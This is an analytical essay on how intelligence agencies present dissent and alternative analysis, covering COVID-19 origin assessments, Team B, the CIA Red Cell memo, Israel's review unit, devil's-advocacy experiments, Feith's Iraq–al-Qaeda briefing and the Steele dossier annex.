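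CBS News' *Intelligence agencies unlikely to find origins of COVID-19 without cooperation from China* reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 with low confidence, while one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence. Neither the number of agencies on each side nor their confidence levels settle the question, because agencies that have read the same reports do not independently confirm each other, and an agency's moderate confidence may depend on an assumption that the others reject.

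ODNI published a fuller, 17-page report that autumn. According to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*, it includes a section titled "The Case for the Laboratory-Associated Incident Hypothesis". One agency sincerely held this view, although the title could suggest an argument assigned to a red team. The report disclosed some of the agency's reasoning without naming the agency.

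The next public report, ODNI (2023), had the opposite gap. It named the Energy Department and the FBI as favouring a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons", but did not give those reasons. The National Intelligence Council and four other agencies still favoured a natural origin, while the CIA and one other agency could not decide. ODNI explained that the agencies differed largely over how to weigh intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. This helps show where they disagreed, but outsiders need both the names and the arguments to judge whether an agency has relevant expertise and whether its reasoning holds up.

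In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19. CBS News quoted its statement that it had "low confidence" in a research-related origin and still considered both explanations plausible. The change did not rest on new intelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Officials of the outgoing Biden administration had requested the work, and the new CIA director, John Ratcliffe, released it. If no other agency had changed its position, five bodies still favoured a natural origin, three favoured a laboratory incident and one was undecided. Reporting the CIA's view as the verdict of US intelligence as a whole would therefore have been wrong.

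Later releases have added detail but have not produced a common answer. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memorandum about the agencies' plan to set up an outside panel. The same advocacy group's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe for* covers a 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, released as Gabbard was leaving office. Livermore's analysts concluded that the conditions for an accidental release had existed in Wuhan. An agency could accept that such a release was possible and still think a natural origin more likely.

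### The British alternative

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee tries to produce a text that all its members can accept. Its members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. They argue over the wording, and any remaining disagreement may appear as a caveat or a second possibility. By convention, the committee's papers do not carry American-style footnotes of dissent.

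Requiring members to agree on a single assessment has advantages. A minister receives one account and cannot choose the agency whose answer suits him. Members who object must persuade their colleagues, and the majority cannot just put the objection in a paragraph at the back. In 2002, such a process might have forced the American agencies to write that experts disagreed about the aluminium tubes and that the evidence did not settle the matter, but it might equally have forced INR to drop its objection.

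In 2002, Brian Jones, who led the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons experts in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, told his superiors in writing that a forthcoming government dossier on Iraq stated some claims too strongly. The published dossier did not disclose his concerns. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that Jones had been right to raise concerns about one of the main claims, and recommended that the intelligence community reconsider how it expressed minority views and uncertainty.

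Critics of the American system say that coordination reduces estimates to bland wording that no agency objects to. John McLaughlin, for example, has complained of watered-down judgments. A possible example is the 2025 memorandum's judgment that Venezuela's leaders "probably sometimes" tolerated the gang's presence. Harding took the phrase as a sign of great uncertainty, which may well be right, but a reader cannot tell whether it reflects real doubt or a compromise between agencies. The criticism does not fit the 2002 estimate, whose majority judgments were far too bold. Allowing dissents may even have made it easier for the majority to be bold, since it did not have to soften its claims to get INR's agreement.

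The complaint that nobody reads footnotes has better support. In July 2003 a senior White House official told reporters that President Bush and Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had not read the estimate's footnotes. An agreed text would avoid that problem only if its drafters were willing to put the disagreement in the main judgment. American drafters can do much the same by printing the dissent beside the disputed claim, as they did with the Energy Department's view of the tubes.

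The majority can leave a dissent unanswered wherever the dissent appears. In the 2002 key judgments, the agencies that accepted the centrifuge explanation did not respond to INR's points about quantities, testing and secrecy. The 2025 memorandum explained why most agencies distrusted the detainees' accounts, so readers could assess the dispute for themselves.

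## Red-team analyses issued as separate intelligence products

Readers see a dissent printed in an estimate alongside the view it disputes, but they usually receive a separate red-team paper on its own. In 1976, the US government gave outsiders the official drafters' evidence to write a separate paper. After September 2001, the CIA set up a standing cell to write provocative memos. Israel's military intelligence has had a permanent review unit since the 1970s.

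### Team B

In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent figures from outside the agencies, believed with some reason that the official estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. According to the CIA historical study *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually dissented in favour of higher figures, expected no more than 900.

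*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) describes how the board won approval for its experiment. In August 1975 its chairman asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis", but William Colby persuaded the board to examine a forthcoming estimate first. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

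Bush and the board chose the members of three outside panels, which covered Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The panels used the same evidence as the agencies' own analysts, the "A Team", who had already begun that year's estimate of Soviet intercontinental forces. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. That panel first met on August 18 and had twelve weeks to write a report.

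That report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), is subtitled "An Alternative View" and opens with a notice that it represents neither "coordinated National Intelligence" nor the views of the Director of Central Intelligence. According to the introduction, the team had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official drafters believed, and the organisers deliberately picked people known for a "more somber view" of the threat. Pipes and his colleagues warned that they had not assessed the Soviet Union's chances of success, that their silence on a subject did not mean they agreed with the estimates, and that they had worked in haste.

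Team B argued that official analysts relied too heavily on technical collection and neglected evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about war. As a result, the analysts assumed those leaders reasoned as Americans would, a mistake known as mirror-imaging. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimates treated Soviet missiles mainly as a deterrent. Team B concluded that the Soviet leadership wanted superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The team also thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

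The members believed what they wrote, even Daniel Graham, who had proposed the labelled artificial dissent two years earlier. The reason for caution is that the organisers chose all ten because they shared an outlook, so their agreement adds little to the argument any one of them could have made.

The Senate committee thought outside review was legitimate but found that the panel's composition had "predetermined" the outcome. In a separate view, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why the estimates had gone wrong should naturally consist of people who disagreed with them. His argument defends Team B's role as a critic of the estimates but not its own forecast, which no one on the panel was assigned to challenge. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise disguised a political attempt to make the estimate bleaker.

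The A Team could have done that, but the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate prominent and articulate opponents. One outsider boasted to the New York Times that "sometimes we left them speechless". According to the committee, the two technical panels had a more useful exchange with the agencies, perhaps because their questions were narrower. Even there, the two sides did not always agree. The Times reported that the outsiders thought Soviet missiles might land within a fifteenth of a nautical mile of their targets, while the agencies' analysts thought a quarter of a mile more likely and said there was no hard evidence for the lower figure.

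### How Team B reached the public

The official and unofficial views were easy to tell apart on paper. The *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* lists Team B's report, dated December 1, and the official estimate, dated December 21, as separate documents. Bush's covering memorandum for the estimate survives in a file from Stoertz (1978), *SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise*. In it, he called the estimate his "official appraisal" and noted that the differing views of board members (the agencies' representatives) were in italics.

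By then, people who knew about the exercise had leaked Team B's conclusions. Bush complained in the memorandum that the leaks had led to press allegations that Team B had pressured the drafters into their judgments. He denied this but accepted that the outsiders had "some effect", and wrote that successive estimates had already been growing starker as evidence accumulated.

A Times story of December 26, 1976, preserved in Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Handwriting, 1/3/1977 (2)* (1977), shows how the official estimate and the outsiders' analysis became entangled. The headline said a new CIA estimate had found the Soviet Union seeking superiority in arms, and a line below it attributed the sombre assessment to outside advisers. The article identified the outsiders and reported that the organisers had wanted pessimists. It also reported that General George Keegan, the Air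 Force's intelligence chief, was said to believe that the insiders had shifted "180 degrees". The Senate committee later rejected that claim.

Some readers made the opposite mistake and attributed the official estimate to Team B. In The Harvard Crimson's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals*, the physicist Bernard Feld said he tended to "discount" the CIA estimate because "well-known spokesmen for the American Right" had prepared it. Those spokesmen had prepared the report of Team B, the outside panel, while professional intelligence officers had drafted the estimate.

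The notice at the front of Team B's report could not prevent either mistake, because the public did not have the report. Moynihan wrote that the central part of it never appeared in the press. People who hear only a report's conclusion, from an official on the telephone, do not see its disclaimer.

Team B's influence also did not depend on whether it was right. Moynihan observed in 1978 that its view of Soviet intentions had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, which is hostile to the exercise, includes the claim that the reports became the intellectual basis for the "window of vulnerability", the argument that American missiles would soon be open to a Soviet first strike. It also describes the leak as an attempt to damage Jimmy Carter's presidential campaign, but the Senate committee could not determine who was responsible.

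The historian and former official Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Team B*, judged that "virtually all" of the team's criticisms proved wrong. Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the team's report and argues that some of the analytical failings it identified still affect American assessments. The two positions are partly compatible, since mirror-imaging can be a real fault even if Team B overcorrected for it. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a critique in the CIA's own files, took roughly this view. It called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that the agencies did too little to understand Soviet thinking.

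### The CIA Red Cell

Unlike Team B, which was a single exercise with a single target, the Red Cell had a standing assignment to write about anything. George Tenet ordered it created within two days of the September 11 attacks and, according to Marchio, wanted it to "think unconventionally" and produce papers that would provoke thought rather than provide authoritative assessment. Clement notes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that most of the staff were CIA analysts.

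The blog Isegoria carries an account of the cell's early days, apparently from Micah Zenko's book on red teams. The first group deliberately included no terrorism experts and only one Middle East specialist. It wrote three-page memos with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave", in which analysts speculated about Osama bin Laden's thinking. Some senior analysts resented having non-experts question their work, and others later admitted envying the cell's freedom.

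An experienced reader can tell from a title like that what kind of paper it is. Unlike an agency that dissents from an estimate, the cell did not need to claim any special knowledge of the subject. It also helps readers to know that the cell lacked specialists, because outsiders may spot an assumption that experts no longer notice but may equally miss a fact that every expert knows.

### The memo leaked in August 2010

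On August 25, 2010, WikiLeaks published one of these papers, the Red Cell's *What If Foreigners See the United States as an “Exporter of Terrorism”?* (2010). The three-page paper was classified secret and could not be shared with foreigners. It described Americans who had carried out or supported violence abroad, including David Headley, who scouted targets for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, and Irish-Americans who financed the IRA. It then considered what might happen if other governments came to see this as a pattern. They might, for example, ask Washington to hand over American suspects or refuse to let it take suspects from their territory.

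The first page is headed "CIA Red Cell" and, below that, "A Red Cell Special Memorandum". According to a notice on the same page, the Director of Intelligence, who ran the CIA's analysis, had told the cell to take a "pronounced 'out-of-the-box' approach" that would "provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint". The notice also gives a telephone number for comments.

This notice identifies the writers and their purpose but, unlike Team B's notice, does not state that the memo is not the CIA's own assessment. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* reported that the CIA's website did make the distinction. The website's wording was much like Tenet's original charge. A reader with only the memo would have had to infer the distinction from the phrase "alternative viewpoint".

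The text also mixes at least three kinds of statement. The Headley case is a matter of record, the refusal to hand over suspects is a hypothetical consequence, and the claim that foreign terrorists were "likely to increase" their use of American recruits abroad is a forecast. Readers cannot tell from the notice whether "likely" reflects the analysts' real estimate or is part of the provocation.

The CIA responded that such products were "clearly identified as coming from the Agency's 'Red Cell'" and were designed simply to provoke thought and present different points of view. The Press Herald attributed the statement to the spokeswoman Marie Harf, while an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report, *WikiLeaks releases CIA analysis, no bombshell revelations* (2010), attributed the same words to her colleague George Little. The statement was accurate about the memo's origin, but an outsider might not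 have understood what that origin implied. The news coverage gives some evidence on this point.

The Press Herald opened with the claim that America had long been an exporter of terrorism, "according to a secret CIA analysis", and introduced the Red Cell and its job in the second paragraph. The article almost certainly came from the Washington Post, since Nakashima (2010), *WikiLeaks releases CIA paper on U.S. as 'Exporter of Terrorism'*, has nearly the same text, so the two are not independent examples. AFP began with "a CIA memo" and introduced the cell in its third paragraph, where it explained that such an analysis was meant to offer an alternative to the view of the agency's leaders. Global News' *WikiLeaks releases CIA memo on U.S. terror recruits* followed the same order, and the Los Angeles Times mentioned the cell in its fourth paragraph.

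Other coverage went further. The Jerusalem Post's *US called an 'exporter of terrorism' in CIA report* opened with the flat claim that, according to a CIA analysis, the United States "is" an exporter of terrorism. The headline of SHINE's *CIA warns of fallout if US 'exports terrorism'* attributed the warning to the agency itself. Emptywheel's blog post *New WikiLeak* said in its headline that the CIA "admits" the country exports terror, although the text correctly identified the Red Cell. Democracy Now!'s short item *WikiLeaks Releases CIA Report* (2010) mentioned only "a CIA memo". By contrast, *The latest WikiLeaks revelation* (Crampton, 2010) called the document "a CIA Red Cell memo" straight away.

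In these outlets' coverage, verbs such as "warns" and "admits" presented a paper by a few assigned contrarians as the CIA's position. A reader who saw only the headline or first sentence would have had no reason to suspect that it wasn't. Calling it a CIA memo was accurate, since the cell was part of the CIA, and the memo's historical examples would have been just as true in an official assessment.

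Because the whole document leaked, reporters could see from the Red Cell's label who had written it, and most of them reported this within a few paragraphs. The label also let the CIA credibly play down the memo without disowning its staff. Team B's notice had done much less for the public because its report had stayed secret. But the Red Cell's label did not control how reporters ordered the story, and "Red Cell" meant little to most of their readers. One leak cannot show how the same outlets would have treated an unlabelled memo; experiments on disclaimers are better suited to that question.

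A stronger notice might have helped a little. If the first line had read "This is not the CIA's assessment", a reporter would have found "CIA admits" harder to justify. But the title would probably still have dominated the headlines, because its phrase "exporter of terrorism" was the most striking thing in the document and the cell had chosen it to be striking.

### Israel's review unit

Team B's analysis and the leaked memo reached people who could mistake them for official views. In Israel, the complaint is that recipients of the contrary view did not act on it.

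Israeli military intelligence, like its American counterpart, failed to foresee the October 1973 war. In 1974, on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, it set up a unit to contradict the assessments of its other branches. The unit's formal name translates as the Department of Control, according to Al Majalla, but people often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite turns out to be true. The unit is permanent, unlike Team B, and has a specific target, unlike the Red Cell. That target is the prevailing judgment of its own organisation.

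The unit had weakened by 2023. Bar (2024) wrote in *7 October* that military intelligence had reduced the number of officers in the unit and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had "lost its relevance" by the time of the Hamas attack. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* reported that a handful of staff remained. The commander's rank matters because a junior officer who contradicts a general's assessment needs someone senior to insist that the general respond.

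The unit's head nevertheless challenged the view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 quoting a letter he wrote on December 3, after the attack. By his account, he sent notes to all military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26. He made the same case in person at an annual strategic assessment session on September 26 and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

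He mainly argued that Hamas would "soon launch a confrontation" because its strategic position was changing as Israel and Saudi Arabia moved towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority showed signs of recovery. In the passages that Channel 12 quoted, he did not predict a date or a mass invasion across the border. His analysis gave commanders a reason to question their main assumption and perhaps raise their level of alert, but those passages did not describe a plan of attack to defend against.

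It is less clear how commanders received these warnings. The Times of Israel reports no reply, and the officer was describing his own conduct after a disaster, when he had good reason to emphasise his foresight. The wide distribution of the notes makes his account easier to check but does not prove that anyone read them closely. There is good evidence that the warnings did not change the prevailing assessment. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the army's later investigations, described a failure at every military and political level to consider that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

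A better-documented rebuff was to a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. IDA, an American research organisation, quotes the sergeant as warning that a Hamas attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant did not belong to the review unit, so this reply does not show how anyone answered the unit's chief.

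The sergeant's case does, however, weaken one explanation for the neglect. Commanders could have discounted the unit's notes because its job was to disagree, and it would have done so whatever Hamas did. But the sergeant had no such assignment and offered more specific evidence, which a senior officer also dismissed. The belief that Hamas was deterred seems to have been strong enough to withstand both sincere and assigned challenges. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) attributes more of the neglect to civilian leaders, whose worldviews and political priorities affect whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. Changing how red-team analyses were issued would not have solved that problem.

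### Experiments on assigned opposition

The cases cannot show whether assigned opposition improves judgment in general, because nobody knows what the same officials would have decided without it. Psychologists and management researchers have tested the question more directly, mostly with small groups.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, gave a business case to 120 MBA students in groups of four. Some groups discussed the case until they reached consensus. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members proposed a plan and the other half criticised it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members proposed a plan, the other half built a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the two sides then debated. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups above those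 of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

But the students in the consensus groups were happier, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to work with the same people again. That fits the irritation the Red Cell caused among senior analysts, and it suggests why a manager might prefer a challenge process that troubles no one. The comparison also applies to Team B, which was supposed to produce alternative estimates. The Senate committee complained that Team B had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, which moved it away from dialectical inquiry and towards devil's advocacy.

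Schwenk (1990), in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the results of earlier experiments. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation presented without criticism. Dialectical inquiry had no comparable overall advantage, so the extra benefit that Schweiger and colleagues saw may depend on the task or the setting. Schwenk's comparison is the more relevant one for an agency deciding whether to issue an estimate unchallenged, and it favours having a critic.

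A critic's sincerity may also matter. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned argument, and one known to disagree with it. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three, including the advocate known to believe the argument.

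This last result raises a concern about standing review units. The Israeli officer appears to have believed his warning, but he was in a post where he was supposed to disagree. If his colleagues responded as the participants did, his sincerity would not have offset the effect of his assigned role. However, the experiment measured the ideas people produced in a discussion, not whether those ideas were correct or whether anyone later acted on them.

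Findings from student groups may not apply to intelligence agencies. A business case puts all the evidence in a few pages, and no one is trying to deceive the students. Judges can grade the answers the same week, whereas Team B's claims took years to check. The students have no careers invested in an earlier forecast, and they hear the criticism in person, whereas a minister reads a red-team paper alone, perhaps after the analysts criticized in it have stopped listening.

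The experiments suggest that criticism tends to expose weak assumptions and that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for a real one. They do not show how large either effect would be among experienced analysts, and they did not test printed labels. They also suggest telling readers whether the writers believe the conclusion, which neither the Red Cell's notice nor the Israeli unit's name does. An officer who is normally assigned to argue the opposite case could write at the top of a note that he believes its conclusion.

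## When an alternative analysis looks like an official one

In August and September 2002, the Pentagon policy office gave senior officials a briefing that described much closer ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda than the intelligence agencies had found. People later argued over whether the office's staff were right and whether they should have done the work at all, but Thomas Gimble, the acting inspector general, mainly objected that the briefing did not show where the agencies disagreed with it.

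### Three audiences for one briefing

The fullest defence of the work is the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy's *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), written after Douglas Feith had left the office. According to the account, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Feith about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda in January 2002. The reply mentioned "few direct links" and stronger indirect ones. In July, Wolfowitz told his special assistant to prepare a briefing for Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense. Two analysts on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to Feith's organisation helped write it. Press accounts often credit the Office of Special Plans, another part of Feith's organisation, but the inspector general's draft report stated that that office had done none of this work.

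One of the DIA analysts had already found a 1998 CIA report that Osama bin Laden had asked for and received training from an Iraqi service, and she wanted the DIA to circulate the underlying reports more widely. By her account, a senior military intelligence analyst replied that doing so would be "playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". He also objected, fairly, that the information was old and asked how she knew it was true. But if she quoted him correctly, one of his reasons for not circulating the intelligence was political, and an outside critic was right to challenge that.

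On July 25 she wrote a memo, "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case", which listed reported contacts and argued that the agencies should formally find Iraq complicit in al-Qaeda's terrorism. A DIA counterterrorism analyst reviewed its 26 points on August 14 and disagreed with more than half, according to the record of the Senate Armed Services Committee's February 2007 hearing. The briefing slides were based on the same points.

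The staff briefed Rumsfeld, then George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and finally Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. The slides changed over the course of these briefings.

| Audience in 2002 | Slide criticising the agencies | Wording before "Iraqi coordination with al Qaida specifically related to 9/11" |
|---|---|---|
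| Rumsfeld, August 8 | Included | "One indication of" |
| Tenet, August 15 | Left out | "One possible indication of" |
| Hadley and Libby, September | Included | "Some indications of possible" |

Both sides agree that the staff left out the critical slide, "Fundamental Problems with How Intelligence Community is Assessing Information", when they briefed Tenet. The slide accused the agencies of demanding something like courtroom proof, of underestimating how hard Iraq and al-Qaeda would try to hide a relationship, and of assuming that secular and religious extremists would not cooperate. Feith wrote that its critical tone might have distracted from the discussion at the CIA. Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, called the omission "mighty bloody suspicious".

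Feith's explanation is plausible, since people often soften a criticism when they deliver it in person. The rest of the briefing also made fairly clear that the staff thought the agencies had neglected some reports. But Tenet, who could have answered the accusation, did not see it in the slides he was shown, so Hadley and Libby saw it without his answer. As Gimble understood it, Tenet did not learn of the White House briefing until about two years later.

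Tenet called the briefing "useful" at the time. He later told Gimble's investigators that he had disagreed with it and had been politely ending the meeting. He arranged for the intelligence analysts and the policy staff to discuss their differences on August 20. The CIA then made some changes to a report it was drafting on Iraq and terrorism. According to Gimble, the agency also offered to record the remaining disagreements in footnotes, but the policy staff declined because they thought it inappropriate for a policy office to footnote an intelligence paper. The policy office disputed this account in its comments, saying it had no conclusions of its own to put in a footnote.

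About three weeks after that meeting, the staff briefed Hadley and Libby with slides that did not mention the agencies' objections. The staff had a respectable reason for staying out of the CIA's report, but their role did not prevent them from recording the CIA's position in their own briefing.

### The inspector general's finding

The report, number 07-INTEL-04, is dated February 9, 2007. At first the public could read only a two-page summary. Levin released a declassified version that April, but the report's online listing, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities of the Office of the Under Secretary* (2007), still describes it as classified.

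Gimble found that the policy office's actions were "not illegal or unauthorized" but were, "in our opinion, inappropriate". His reason appears in two versions. In the report's unclassified executive summary, which Miles (2007) quotes in *IG Report*, a Defense Department news story, the actions were inappropriate because the assessments "were intelligence products" that "did not clearly show the variance" between their conclusions and the agencies' consensus. In the draft report, as the policy office quotes it, the products "were, in some cases, shown as intelligence products". Gimble used nearly the same words as the draft when he testified.

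Both versions include the failure to show the variance. They differ on whether the briefing was an intelligence product or merely looked like one. A clearer label on the cover page might have solved the problem if the briefing only looked like an intelligence product, but not if its contents made it one. At the hearing Gimble defended both ideas. He told one senator that analysing and distributing intelligence had made the briefing an intelligence product, whoever wrote it. But when senators asked what the staff had done wrong, he kept returning to the disagreements the briefing had left out.

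### Wrong, unofficial and unmarked

An analysis is wrong if its conclusions are false or go further than the evidence allows. The briefing had serious problems of this kind. One slide included the line "Intelligence indicates cooperation in all categories; mature, symbiotic relationship". The CIA and the DIA "disavowed" any such relationship, according to the passage of the declassified report quoted in *Levin Releases Newly Declassified Pentagon Inspector General Report on Intelligence Assessment Activities* (Office of Senator Carl Levin, 2007).

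Another slide's list of "known" contacts included an April 2001 meeting in Prague between Mohammed Atta, the lead September 11 hijacker, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The Czech intelligence service had made the claim and still stood by it in the summer of 2002, but the CIA had already described the evidence as contradictory that June. Gimble testified that the meeting was later shown not to have happened, but the label "known" was unjustified in 2002 regardless of later findings.

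Even so, Gimble did not base his main criticism on these errors. He told the committee that "we do not have a conclusion which side is right". This fits awkwardly with his written answer to Levin that the available intelligence did not fully support the briefing's conclusions, and with his complaint that the office had not provided the "most accurate analysis of intelligence". According to Feith, in *It was right to ask tough questions about CIA*, Gimble explained that by this phrase he meant only that the briefing differed from the consensus. If so, he chose his words badly. The agencies' consensus can be wrong, as their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons showed, and an outsider who contradicts it may be more accurate.

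An analysis is unofficial if its authors cannot speak for the body responsible for the official assessment. Gimble's report also partly treated this as a fault. Levin's *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing* (2007) quotes the report's finding that the office was "inappropriately performing" activities that belonged to the intelligence agencies. This finding is hard to reconcile with the draft report's concession that the secretary of defense had the latitude to "interchange roles and responsibilities" within his department. The staff were also working at the direction of Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz.

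Feith's office also sent Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz a blunter criticism, a written critique of the CIA paper "Iraq and al Qaeda, Interpreting a Murky Relationship". The critique contained the advice that the "CIA's interpretation ought to be ignored". Gimble did not object to how the office handled this internal document, and told the committee that the office had no duty to show it to the CIA. The critique was as unofficial as the briefing, but a reader could hardly have missed that the CIA held a different view, or which paper presented that view.

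An analysis is unmarked if readers cannot tell from it how it relates to the official assessment. The best-supported part of Gimble's finding is that the briefing was unmarked in this sense, and that would hold even if every claim in it had been true. The policy office pointed out that every version was marked "draft" or "draft working papers". Readers could learn from those labels that the text might change, but not that intelligence analysts had already examined the underlying points and rejected more than half.

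### Feith's defence

Feith thought Gimble's objection was nearly absurd. "Of course it was at variance!" he wrote. "It was a critique." Wolfowitz had asked his staff to read the intelligence without assuming that Iraq's secular government and Islamic extremists would refuse to work together. After the August 8 briefing he told them that the goal was "not to produce a consensus product, but rather to scrub one another's arguments", which Feith's staff could not have done by repeating the agencies' view.

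His defenders could also point to the Senate Intelligence Committee's unanimous finding in 2004 that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's work. Some analysts told the committee that the questions had led them to recheck their files, where they found information they had overlooked. But the policy office's comments also include the committee's conclusion that the Pentagon staff's work had not changed any of the agencies' analytical judgments about Iraqi support for terrorism. The questioning seems to have made the agencies' papers more complete without persuading the agencies that the Pentagon staff were right.

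The gap between the two sides was also narrower than some critics suggested. Tenet told Congress that there was "solid reporting" of senior-level contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda going back a decade, and that some reporting described Iraqi training in poisons and gases. The policy office argued that it had applied the description "mature, symbiotic" only to the categories on a slide headed "What Would Each Side Want From a Relationship?", such as training and finance, and that it had not claimed there were joint terrorist operations.

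This correction is useful, but contacts and some reported training still do not amount to cooperation in every category on the slide. The line also began with "Intelligence indicates", which attributed the staff's own interpretation to the intelligence itself. "We think these reports suggest" would have been just as critical of the CIA, and it would have made clear that the judgment was the staff's and not the agencies'.

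The briefing's form also weakens the claim that it was simply a critique. Its title was "Assessing the Relationship Between Iraq and al Qaida", and it ended with a slide of "Findings". Gimble said that only one slide criticized the agencies' handling of the evidence, and the staff removed that slide when they briefed Tenet. Feith did tell Tenet at the start of their meeting that the briefing was only one way of looking at the information and not necessarily the correct one. Feith did not attend the White House briefing, and Gimble had no record of what the staff said there.

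The strongest argument for Feith is that his audience knew who was briefing them. Robert Blackwill and Ed Rogers, two former White House officials, wrote in The Washington Times (2007) that Hadley and Libby "would clearly not confuse" his staff with an intelligence team. According to Feith, Gimble himself accepted that Rumsfeld and Tenet could not have made that mistake. Hadley and Libby also regularly received the agencies' own papers.

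Gimble could not refute this in his report because his office never interviewed Hadley. Gimble first told the senators that it had, then corrected himself. This lack of evidence should count against any claim that the White House was deceived. But Hadley could have known that the briefers came from the Pentagon without knowing about the August 20 meeting or which of their points the DIA had rejected. The briefers knew about those objections, which would have helped him judge the briefing.

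Later readers may not even know who wrote an analysis. In October 2003 Feith sent the Senate Intelligence Committee a separate classified memorandum on Iraq and al-Qaeda, and the following month someone leaked it to the Weekly Standard magazine. Vice President Dick Cheney publicly recommended the magazine's article as "your best source of information" and said it drew on "an assessment" by the Defense Department. Readers who followed his advice could have mistaken a policy office's selection of reports for the government's best judgment.

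Feith's last argument was that if officials get into trouble for challenging the agencies, fewer of them will do it, and the consensus will be harder to correct. This would be a powerful objection to a ban on alternative analysis, but Gimble did not ask for one. He told the senators that alternative analysis was not "altogether bad" and could be useful if it presented both sides. His draft report had recommended only that policy products state the agencies' consensus and the basis for any disagreement with it.

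The policy office replied that even this would force it to check every policy paper with the agencies, in case one of them disagreed. The recommendation would have been excessive if applied to all policy work, but that was a weak reason for leaving the objections out of this briefing. The briefing was entirely about what the intelligence showed, and the staff who wrote it had heard the objections in person. The final report contained no recommendations, because Gimble thought that closer relations between the Pentagon and the agencies had made a repeat less likely.

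His office did at least print the policy office's rebuttal in an appendix to the report, as The Washington Times (2007) reported in April. A reader of the full document can compare the finding with the strongest case against it, which Hadley and Libby could not do from their slides.

### Borrowing authority by attachment

A text can also gain authority from the document it is attached to. In December 2016 President Barack Obama ordered an assessment of Russian interference in that year's election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency wrote it, and concluded that President Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win. The most highly classified version had a two-page annex summarising the Steele dossier, a set of reports by the former British intelligence officer Christopher Steele that contained unverified allegations about Trump and Russia. The Clinton campaign and the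 Democratic National Committee had paid for the research through a law firm.

In the text of the annex that the government declassified in 2020, the agencies warned that they had only limited corroboration of the reporting and had not used it to reach their conclusions. They also disclosed that the source had collected it for private clients, but they did not identify the clients as the losing side in the election or name them at all, which a reader would have wanted to know.

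The annex was a compromise. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's bipartisan report of April 2020, the FBI insisted that Steele's material fell within the president's request, while CIA officials objected to including it with the agencies' analysis. The FBI had a point, since critics could have accused the agencies of hiding the material from the president if they had left it out and it had later proved important. But the agencies could have sent it to him separately, as a raw and largely unverified report.

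John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, ordered the agency's own analysts to review the assessment, and the CIA published their review in July 2025. The reviewers strongly criticised the decision to include the dossier, though they did not reject the assessment as a whole. They reported that the CIA's deputy director for analysis had warned John Brennan, the director in 2016, that including the dossier in any form would endanger the credibility of the entire paper. They also found that the classified main text referred to the annex in a bullet point beneath the judgment that Putin had aspired to help Trump. In their view, this reference implicitly presented unsubstantiated claims as supporting evidence.

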